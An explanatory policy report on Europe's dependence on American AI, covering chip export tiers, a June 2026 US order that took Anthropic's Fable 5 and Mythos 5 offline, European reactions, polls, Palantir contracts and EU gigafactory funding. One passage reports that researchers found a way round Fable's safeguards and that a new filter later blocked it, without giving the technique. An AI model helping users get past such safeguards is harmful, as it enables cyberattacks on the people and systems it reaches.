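The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers to keep advanced chips from reaching China through third countries, and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and among close allies. Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were in Tier 1 and could buy chips almost freely. The other 17 were in Tier 2, with countries such as India and Saudi Arabia. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes this as a split between western and much of eastern Europe, which is roughly right, though Austria, Portugal and Luxembourg were also in Tier 2.

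A Tier 2 country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, apart from small orders and some special permissions. That was generous for Slovenia in 2025. But the EU was planning AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a single one in Warsaw or Vienna would have exceeded the limit.

Two features of the rule could turn its cap into leverage. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Large cloud companies from the United States or Tier 1 countries could also apply for a general permission to build in Tier 2 countries, within limits. A Polish customer might therefore have found it easier to rent computing from Microsoft than to find a Polish company with enough chips, which would have deepened Poland's dependence on American companies.

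The European Commission objected at once that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The caps never took effect, because the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal two days before most companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration as saying that the rule had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, instead of a repeal. Either way, the rule no longer constrains European buyers, but it showed that an American administration was willing to ration chips to EU members and to treat some better than others.

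Export controls on chips meet all three conditions more fully than anything else in AI. But they take effect slowly because existing data centres keep running, which gives the target months or years to negotiate.

| Channel | American hub | Legal authority | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | CLOUD Act and section 702 | European clouds, after a long move |
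| Sanctions | Suppliers of everyday software | Sanctions law | Days for one person, much longer for an institution |
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers | Export controls | Hardly any of equal quality, but existing chips keep working |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Export controls, on a disputed reading | Often another model the same day |

### The order of 12 June 2026

The controls on Anthropic's models are the fullest example so far of Washington's leverage. They were repealed 18 days after they were ordered, and many of the people involved publicly explained their actions.

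On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to protect important software. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in.

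Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Officials first asked for a voluntary halt. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites one official as saying that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* mentions reports of a ninety-minute ultimatum. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June.

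The Commerce Department usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, often after inviting comments. It can also privately tell one company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now requires a licence. The requirement applies at once, and although the company may apply for a licence, in practice it has to stop until it gets one. Commerce has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

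The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco, American law treats this as an export to France. The rule applies to engineers on ordinary work visas, but not to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Anthropic therefore had to lock some of its staff out of the models they were working on. Rozenshtein pointed out that the excluded staff might include people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

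The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Both models were off worldwide by 12:25 the next morning, when *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the news. The whole process had taken about seven hours. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

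### Two accounts of the danger

The government said it was concerned that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, said that the flaw had made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a congressional committee in July that the letter relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He had been asked about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive, which he would neither confirm nor deny.

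Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it in a statement that night. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It called the technique narrow because it unlocked one kind of behaviour and left the other safeguards in place, and said other public models could find the same minor flaws without any such technique. It argued that, by the order's standard, no frontier developer could release a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair procedure.

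Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, for much the same reason. The public evidence leans towards Anthropic on this technique, but it doesn't settle whether officials acted unreasonably given the information they had that Friday.

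In February Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. So an official might have supported the order out of fear of cyberattacks, dislike of Anthropic, or both.

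### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's legal argument had weak points. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, yet the order applied to all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation process that comes with that power. Kessler answered in July that an "is informed" letter did not need the usual review by other departments.

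A bigger difficulty is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights (its trained parameters), so they cannot run their own copy. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives evidently agreed, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access.

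The Commerce Department could reply that some of a model's abilities do leave the country through "distillation", in which a user asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak and compares it with how the same regulations treat ordinary programs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export.

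An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. Farrell and Newman's second condition is legal authority, but a plausible claim to authority can be enough for a few weeks, because a company will usually obey first and argue afterwards.

### How access came back

Access returned in stages, and Americans got it first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios obtained. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to restore access for its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week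 government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

On the same day, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, so no export order was necessary.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time,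 although it blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

Most foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. On 30 June only American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. AI companies are only nominally free to release new models without first showing them to the government. In July Kessler told Congress that the companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for doing so.

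### European reactions

The Commission's first response, on Sunday 14 June, was measured. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, repeated the line from the dispute over chips that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The EU also asked for cooperation on frontier models, according to *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026).

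National politicians were blunter. Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister who is running for president, said "the AI wars have started" and compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella, who leads the far-right National Rally, said that countries without their own models would depend more and more on the choices of others, and asked for faster support for Mistral. In the Netherlands, the far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" and called for Dutch models. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected the last two statements and several like them within a day of the shutdown. Bardella and Wilders are nationalists who might have been expected to sympathise with Trump, so the complaints came from beyond his usual European critics.

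Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that "Europe is better off without these models" because they brought serious cybersecurity risks and had inadequate safeguards. Christakis and AI Frontiers disagreed, because attackers will eventually get tools of this quality, and a European bank or hospital that cannot use them to find its own weaknesses will then be worse off. Salla's argument has some force for Fable, which anyone could use, but less for Mythos, which only vetted defenders had. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access to Mythos just before the order.

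Some early statements described the order accurately but not its effect. Bardella spoke of a suspension for "all non-American nationals", and Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, of restrictions on non-Americans. Readers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Americans were still using Fable that weekend.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that the dependence was something "we have always known, but never really felt". That seems a fair description of what changed, since Europe was already as dependent on 11 June as it was on 13 June.

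### What the cut-off proves

The case shows that Washington can remove a leading model from every country in the world within hours, with one letter to one company. The government did not have to warn its allies or publish its evidence. When the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption, the White House told it there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports. NATO, which had been using Mythos, also lost access.

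The episode does not prove that Washington meant to coerce Europe, and Christakis makes the best case against that reading. If the reports are right, officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, including Americans. They then looked for a law that would do this quickly, but none existed, because no American agency can recall an AI model as it might recall a medicine. Export control was the closest thing available, and it always distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. On this view, the restriction depended on nationality because of the law officials happened to use. The United States made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it.

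This argument fits the first two weeks better than the period from 26 June, when American organisations could use Mythos 5 and their European counterparts could not. By then the government was choosing whom to readmit, and it chose Americans. That still falls short of coercion, which normally involves a demand, and nobody has reported that Washington asked any European government for anything in return. It did make demands of Anthropic, and got most of what it wanted. So far the case is better evidence of American leverage over American companies than over Europeans, who were affected as those companies' customers.

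It also does not look like part of a plan. In an interview with Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, pointed out that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips behind such models go to China. A government with a careful strategy for controlling AI would probably not have let this happen.

This may give European ministers only limited comfort, because Washington's intentions can change with the next dispute and the legal method is now familiar there. Lagarde worries that a trade partner could threaten to withdraw models. Such a threat requires only the ability to carry it out, which Washington demonstrated in June 2026.

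How much leverage such a threat would give Washington depends on what substitutes are available. In June it gave fairly little for most purposes, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Chinese open-weight models were all still available. AI Frontiers expected only modest economic harm, partly because few European public services had yet built American models deeply into their work. Cyber defenders lost more, since no other model was as good as Mythos at their task. An order would give Washington more leverage if it covered every American frontier model, or if it came after European hospitals and tax offices had spent five years rebuilding their routines around a single supplier.

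Using this power also has drawbacks for the United States. The ban affected foreign researchers on whom American laboratories rely, and it gave investors reason to wonder whether those laboratories could sell their products. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. These drawbacks probably help explain why the controls ended so soon, and they would be greater in a longer cut-off.

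The slowest consequence of using this leverage is that customers leave. Farrell and Newman expected that the more a state exploited its hubs, the more others would try to build alternatives to them. They give the example of Britain, which dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War and planned to use them against its enemies. Germany responded by developing wireless.

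## What Europeans fear, and how well founded each fear is

Europeans who want to rely less on American AI fear different things. A general may worry that a foreign engineer could read secret files, and a central banker that a trade partner could withdraw a model during tariff talks. Six fears are common: sudden loss of access, foreign access to data, profits and skills flowing abroad, military and police reliance on American software, loss of the power to make their own rules, and exclusion from an economy transformed by AI. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and a few would remain even if the US government were entirely friendly.

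### What the polls measure

The most quoted figure, that 83% of Europeans are concerned, comes from a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and cloud storage as an alternative to American services. According to TechRadar's *A surprising number of them said yes*, the 83% worry about society's dependence on Big Tech and about the dominance of a few hyperscalers. People can have these worries without having any view on the US government. TechSpot reports that Proton surveyed 3,000 people in the UK, France and Germany, so the figure covers only two EU countries. Proton's *European digital independence survey 2026* (2026) follows the results with a pitch for the company's products.

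Pollsters with no commercial stake in the results also find widespread concern. Woman Digital's *Digital Decade 2026* summarises the European Commission's Special Eurobarometer, which covers the whole EU. *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (2026) describes a survey that the polling firms SWG and Polling Europe presented to members of the European Parliament. The Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany runs a regular EU-wide poll called eupinions.

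| Pollster | Who and when | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer | EU citizens, February to March 2026 | The EU should reduce its digital dependence on third countries | 82% |
| Eurobarometer | Same | Would switch to an EU provider even at slightly higher cost | 58% |
| SWG and Polling Europe | Europeans, presented March 2026 | The US could restrict Europe's access to digital services | 86% think it likely |
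| SWG and Polling Europe | Same | This is already a "real and concrete risk" | 59% |
| eupinions | EU citizens, published May 2026 | The EU should go its own way after decades of cooperation with the US | 73%, up from 63% in 2024 |
| Proton | 3,000 people in the UK, France and Germany, June 2026 | Worry about society's dependence on Big Tech | 83% |
| Proton | 1,500 business decision-makers in three countries, July 2026 | Concerned about losing access to US technology | 74% |

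So Proton's 83% is in line with other polls, but the polls differ on how much the concern matters to people. Support for making the EU less dependent drops by 24 points when the question mentions a slightly higher price. When the Eurobarometer asked what would encourage people to switch to a European provider, half chose better security and reliability and only 33% chose less dependence on non-EU countries, according to ICT Business' *2026 EU Report Shows Digital Progress, Urges Closing Structural Gaps*. Non-EU countries include China as well as the US. The Commission, which pays for the Eurobarometer, was about to propose laws on this subject.

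The Eurobarometer and the SWG survey both predate the June 2026 order against Anthropic, so their results probably reflect a more general loss of trust instead. Reuters published *Only 11% of Europeans view US as ally, survey shows* on 10 June, but a month earlier *Europe’s Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) had found that the United States was still the EU's top ally. The difference probably comes from the questions, since a person can refuse to call America an ally and still rank it above every other country.

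### Losing access overnight

Lagarde, several party leaders and most of the businesses in Proton's second survey fear a sudden cut-off. The June order is the obvious evidence for this fear, but it is a poor example of coercion because Washington asked Europe for nothing in return.

Ukraine offers a better example. *Get over your X*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that American officials threatened to cut off Starlink during talks about access to Ukrainian minerals. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk has denied that there was such a threat. But he also said that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse without the service, and when Poland's foreign minister suggested finding another supplier, Musk replied that "there is no substitute for Starlink".

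ECFR then imagines the same method applied to Europe. In its scenario, Trump issues an executive order in November 2026 that lets him declare a "digital security emergency" and restrict cloud services, AI applications and military software for foreign users. The order lists European digital rules and taxes as threats. Early in 2027, the State Department sanctions Romanian prosecutors, who lose their email and cloud data. The Commerce Department requires a separate licence for each export of advanced AI chips and offers the EU an exemption if it drops its digital rules. Finally, the White House announces that Meta and Apple will not pay €700 million in European fines.

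As far as public reporting shows, Trump issued no such order in November 2026. American suppliers were still eager to serve Europe that month, and debate was mostly about how fast Europeans should move away from them. The closest thing to a cut-off was again in Ukraine, which reported new disruptions to its SpaceX service along the whole front line, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The disruptions alone do not show that anyone in Washington ordered them.

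Most parts of the scenario have a precedent. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor had already lost his email account because of sanctions, and the Biden administration's chip rule offered larger allowances to countries that aligned their policies with America's. But no single order against allies has covered everything from cloud storage to military software. Such an order would also endanger American technology companies' large sales in Europe, which gives them a strong reason to resist. Microsoft has promised to sue if the government orders it to shut down its European cloud.

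ECFR doubts that such promises would hold. The US government could extend an order to the companies' European subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for lower courts to block a president. Owners also have their own interests to protect, and when Musk criticised Trump's budget bill, he faced threats to his companies' subsidies.

A general shutdown therefore seems unlikely, but ministries cannot ignore the possibility. Businesses have already lost access to one product for a few weeks, and many would cope badly with a larger loss. The Drop Times' *Proton Survey Finds 74% Concerned About Losing US Tech Access* reports that 54% of the organisations surveyed could not operate for more than one business day after losing their cloud services or suffering a cyberattack, two different events that Proton combined in one question. Proton also found that 94% had a continuity plan but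 only 44% tested it regularly, which is worrying in either case.

### Foreign access to data

Security services and armed forces, which know most about spying, hold this fear most strongly. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, has used software from the American company Palantir for years. But a French member of parliament said in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale that the agency refuses to install it on the computers it uses for counter-espionage and economic protection. The question is very hostile to Palantir, so its account of the agency's reasons calls for some caution. Euronews (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, said that giving "industry staff" access to the national database was "simply inconceivable at the moment".

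American law plainly allows some of what they fear, though it remains unclear how often American authorities use it against European institutions.

Daum's words apply to a French contractor's engineers as much as to American ones. An army can deal with most of the problem without a European supplier if it runs the software on its own servers and lets only its own staff maintain it, but it then needs staff who can do the work.

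### Profits and skills

Lagarde and many European founders fear that Europeans will pay for AI while the profits and the best jobs go to America. The evidence that Europe is losing companies and skills is fairly good, because many successful European start-ups have moved abroad or been sold to American buyers. The evidence that the profits are going to America is weaker. Frederike Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, points out that the leading laboratories have together lost tens of billions of dollars building frontier models. So far, investors have in effect been subsidising the laboratories' customers, including Europeans.

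That may not last. In an essay Kaltheuner discusses, Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue that AI companies are trying to escape price competition by selling "digital workers" that become very expensive to remove. A supplier could charge a hospital little now and a great deal in five years, when nobody there remembers the old way of working. Kaltheuner asks whether American models on American infrastructure will bring Europe more than their owners take out. The answer depends on future prices and how easily customers can switch, so it is still open.

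This fear does not depend on the US government being hostile, and it would be just as reasonable if the suppliers were Japanese. It belongs with the older European worry about slow growth.

### Armies, police and the Palantir decisions

Palantir sells software that combines large amounts of data from sources such as police files or drone footage, so that people can search it and act on it. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its co-founder Peter Thiel say openly that they put American interests first. *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) reports that an investigation led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money found Palantir contracts with public bodies in at least 11 European countries. *‘A new kind of power’* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) puts the contracts' value at €1.4 billion.

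The French member of parliament who wrote about the DGSI feared that Palantir could stop maintaining its tool overnight, which would disarm the agency within months. On 16 June 2026, four days after the order against Anthropic, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir there. Palantir's contract had not ended, although Semafor's *France's spy agency drops Palantir* said it had. *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*, a Reuters report by Landauro, cites Palantir as saying that the contract, renewed for several years at the end of 2025, "remains fully in force", and the prime minister's office as saying that the change will probably take several years. According to Euronews, ChapsVision had won a first contract with the agency in 2024, so the order against Anthropic can at most have hastened the decision.

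Germany's domestic intelligence service, armed forces and police have made separate decisions about Palantir. The intelligence service is reportedly turning the company down, and *Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026) names ChapsVision's ArgonOS as a possible alternative. The armed forces have left Palantir off their shortlist for a battlefield data system. The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) gives Daum's timetable, with a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. Police in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia were using a limited version of Palantir's software in June. *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) reports that North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state, has since decided to drop it for a German supplier.

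The British case concerns health data. Palantir runs a platform that links hospital records for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a committee of MPs called the company's role "an unacceptable point of weakness". On 16 November health minister James Frith announced that the contract would end in 2029. The campaign group Good Law Project celebrated the decision in *WIN* (2026), while Palantir called it good news for patients. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS had committed itself to only three years from March 2024, with optional extensions up to March 2031. Both reactions therefore make sense, since Frith let the contract run two years past the minimum term but ended it two years before the maximum.

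He has not promised a British successor either. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that foreign firms may bid when the new tender opens in the second half of 2027, and that he did not rule out Palantir. Ministers could have used a break clause in February 2027, but *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (Novara Media, 2026) reports that a review found changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive. This is a clear case of dependence, since the government wants to leave and has a legal right to, but cannot do so quickly without too much disruption.

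Fear of Washington only partly explains the opposition to Palantir in each country. Campaigners also object to its founders' politics and to its work for Israel and for American immigration enforcement. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million police contract over value for money and how the police had handled the purchase.

Palantir's defenders reply that its software is better. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, says he has yet to find another product that can analyse such varied data as flexibly. He is not a neutral judge, but some European officials also concede that no European product matches it exactly. Someone familiar with the German shortlist told Reuters that the remaining options would cover about 80% of what the armed forces need within a year. How much the gap matters depends on what is in the other 20%. Accepting it looks defensible for a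 peacetime army with several years to prepare, but would be much harder to defend in Ukraine, which has used Palantir's system widely in its war with Russia.

### Rules made elsewhere

The Commission, digital rights groups and many members of the European Parliament fear that a dependent Europe will be unable to enforce its own laws. There is direct evidence of American intent. According to ECFR, Trump has used both tariff threats and promises of tariff relief to push the EU to weaken its digital rules.

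The effect of this pressure is less clear. The Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million, so it has not given in entirely. But the EU did not retaliate against Trump's tariffs in 2025, and ECFR cites Europe's military dependence on the United States as one reason. American pressure is also hard to separate from pressure at home, because many European companies want lighter rules too.

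Europe could also lose control without anyone threatening it. Kaltheuner notes that if European offices and schools run on a few American models, American companies decide the prices, the terms of service, the safety measures and whether outsiders may audit them. Europe has always relied on the size of its market, since companies that want European customers must follow European law. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* similarly argues that AI laboratories desperate for steady revenue will find a rich single market attractive. This leverage works well when suppliers have spare capacity. But if computing power is scarce and American customers will buy all of it, a laboratory can do without Europe, at least for a while.

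### Exclusion from an AI economy

*Europe 2031* is the most detailed account of the sixth fear. A small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote this 18,000-word scenario and published it on 11 June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models the next day, which probably drew more attention to the scenario.

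The scenario in *Europe 2031* begins with Europe holding 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States 80%. In 2027 criminals use a powerful open-weight model to launch a wave of ransomware attacks. European organisations that have switched to weaker European providers suffer most, and Washington and Beijing ban open-weight frontier models. In 2029 computing power runs short, and Washington rations frontier AI by country. It puts most of Europe in the second tier, which means losing half of the compute rented from American cloud companies. By 2031 European firms are failing, the euro is under strain, and Washington demands control of ASML, the one company in the supply chain that nobody can replace.

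This can happen only if several assumptions all hold. The first is that AI spreads through the whole economy within years. Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that even transformative technologies spread slowly and unevenly. If they are right, a country with poor access to AI would have time to adjust.

The scenario also requires the best models to stay well ahead of those that Europeans could run themselves. Kaltheuner cites Epoch AI's estimate that the gap has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months, and she calls the scenario a bet that this trend will break. But the shrinking gap is less comforting than it looks, because if AI starts to speed up its own development, even a model only four months behind could be much weaker than its rival.

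The ban on open-weight models is the least convincing step. China uses these models to win customers abroad, so it would be giving up one of its best ways to compete with American companies. A ban also couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The ransomware wave that leads to the ban is easier to believe, since a Chinese open-weight model has already produced working attacks on the Firefox browser.

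The fear of rationing by country is the best founded. The Biden administration's chip rule put EU countries in different tiers, although it never took effect, and in June 2026 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. In the scenario, as in those cases, Washington puts its own users first when there is not enough for everyone, without any particular hostility towards Europe.

The scenario may underestimate Europe's ability to respond. One person told The Parliament Magazine, in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil. That would also hurt European customers, and it would work only if the data centres were in Europe. In the same article, Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute said the portrayal of Brussels officials as out of touch was unfair.

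The fear that Europe could lose a lot by adopting AI late, even without any cut-off, is well founded. The collapse in the scenario requires fast adoption, a lasting lead, no open-weight alternative and rationing all at once. Acting on the scenario would also be expensive if it turned out to be wrong. Its target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, which on its forecast means 55 gigawatts. Kaltheuner calculates that this would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the electricity Germany used in 2024.

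### From fear to a purchase

A fear becomes policy when a minister has a remedy to announce. On the day Lecornu named ChapsVision, he also confirmed that French civil servants would get an assistant built on Mistral's models. The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* describes a "beneficiary class" that France has been building deliberately. ChapsVision's chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, says he wants the company to be "a European champion". The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reports that Valarian and Arrakis, two British start-ups whose founders include former Palantir employees, raised money in July to compete with Palantir.

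The same fear can lead to opposite demands. Someone afraid of losing access to American models may want European ones, or may want a deal that guarantees access to the American ones. *Europe 2031* recommends the second, including partnerships with American companies to build data centres in Europe, which would bring American cloud companies a great deal of business. Kaltheuner attended many closed meetings after it was published, and says that within weeks the discussion had moved from sovereignty to getting frontier models on any terms.

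American cloud companies already sell "sovereign" clouds to worried Europeans, such as Amazon's "European Sovereign Cloud". But the parent companies are still subject to American law, which is the risk many customers most wanted to escape.

Defence ministries gain too, because the fear gives them a reason to pay for systems they control. France is developing a military platform called Arcadia with several suppliers, and wants a version ready for the field by mid-2027. German officials worry that buying it would only shift their dependence from an American company to a French one, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, who wants to replace Palantir within two years, says Europe has plenty of knowledge but that it is "very fragmented".

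The fear is not false just because so many people profit from it, and those who call it overstated often have something to sell as well. In *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*, Oren (2026) reports that Karp told shareholders in August that European institutions would face "rampant terrorism" without Palantir's products, and that he has since accused officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. In the same call, he said that the company's growth in Europe "sucks".

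The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, makes a more disinterested version of the argument, that no country can separate fully from the others in AI. The supply chain supports this, since even ASML's machines contain American parts. Full independence is therefore a poor reason to buy anything, since no seller can provide it. But a buyer can still ask which supplier could stop the service, how soon users would notice, and what they would do then. The hospitals around Rouen are better placed on these questions than Montpellier's because they can choose among several models, though neither system is sovereign.

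## Europe's effort to build its own chips, computing and models

A hospital that wants to leave an American supplier needs an alternative. Since February 2025 the EU has announced investment plans for chips, data centres and AI. Their headline figures add up to more than €600 billion, though some probably count the same money twice. By late 2026 the EU had firmly committed about €1 billion to the gigafactories, its most prominent AI project.

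Much of the difference comes from what the figures include. Public money comes out of an EU or national budget. A private pledge is a statement by companies or investors that they intend to spend, and they can change their minds. A mobilisation target is the total public and private investment that officials hope a programme will bring about. A programme with €5 billion of public money can have a mobilisation target of €50 billion even if no one has promised the other €45 billion.

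### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In Paris in February 2025, Commission President von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion. A group of investors and companies called the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and the EU would add €50 billion, at first from existing programmes. Of the total, €20 billion was for AI gigafactories, very large data centres where European companies could train frontier models.

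The Commission has since changed the gigafactory plan at least twice. The middle row below comes from Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*, and the last row from Bertuzzi's *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

| Date | Sites | Total | EU | Member states | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Four or five | €20 billion fund | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
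| Late 2025 | Four or five | €20 billion | €3.4 billion | €3.4 billion | €13.2 billion |
| July 2026 | Up to seven | About €30 billion | €5 billion | €5 billion | €20 billion |

So the plan grew while its public part shrank. Bertuzzi writes that the Commission first appeared committed to a €20 billion fund and then gradually reduced its promises. The plan still includes a figure of €20 billion, but that is now the amount the Commission hopes private investors will provide.

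The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but they do not pay for its construction, as the European think tank Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. If a gigafactory costs €5 billion, including €4 billion for the equipment, the EU can promise to buy up to €680 million of computing time, and the states must promise at least as much. The companies that build the site must raise the whole €5 billion first, pay all the running costs and find customers for the rest of the capacity.

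Seven such sites would use up almost all of the EU's €5 billion. But the current budget allows the EU to commit only €1 billion, or about €143 million per site. The other €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states are still negotiating. Banks will probably lend less for a gigafactory if its promised EU funding could still be cut.

National contributions are modest so far. France planned to put in €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for a site at the port of Sines, an amount the EU would match (The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026)).

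The call for bids has slipped as well. It opened on 30 July 2026 and was due to close on 12 November. In October the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence that companies have lost interest, since bidders for large contracts usually file at the last minute. In an earlier informal round, the European Commission received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint bid that Nokia and four other firms announced in mid-November. They would spread their capacity over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

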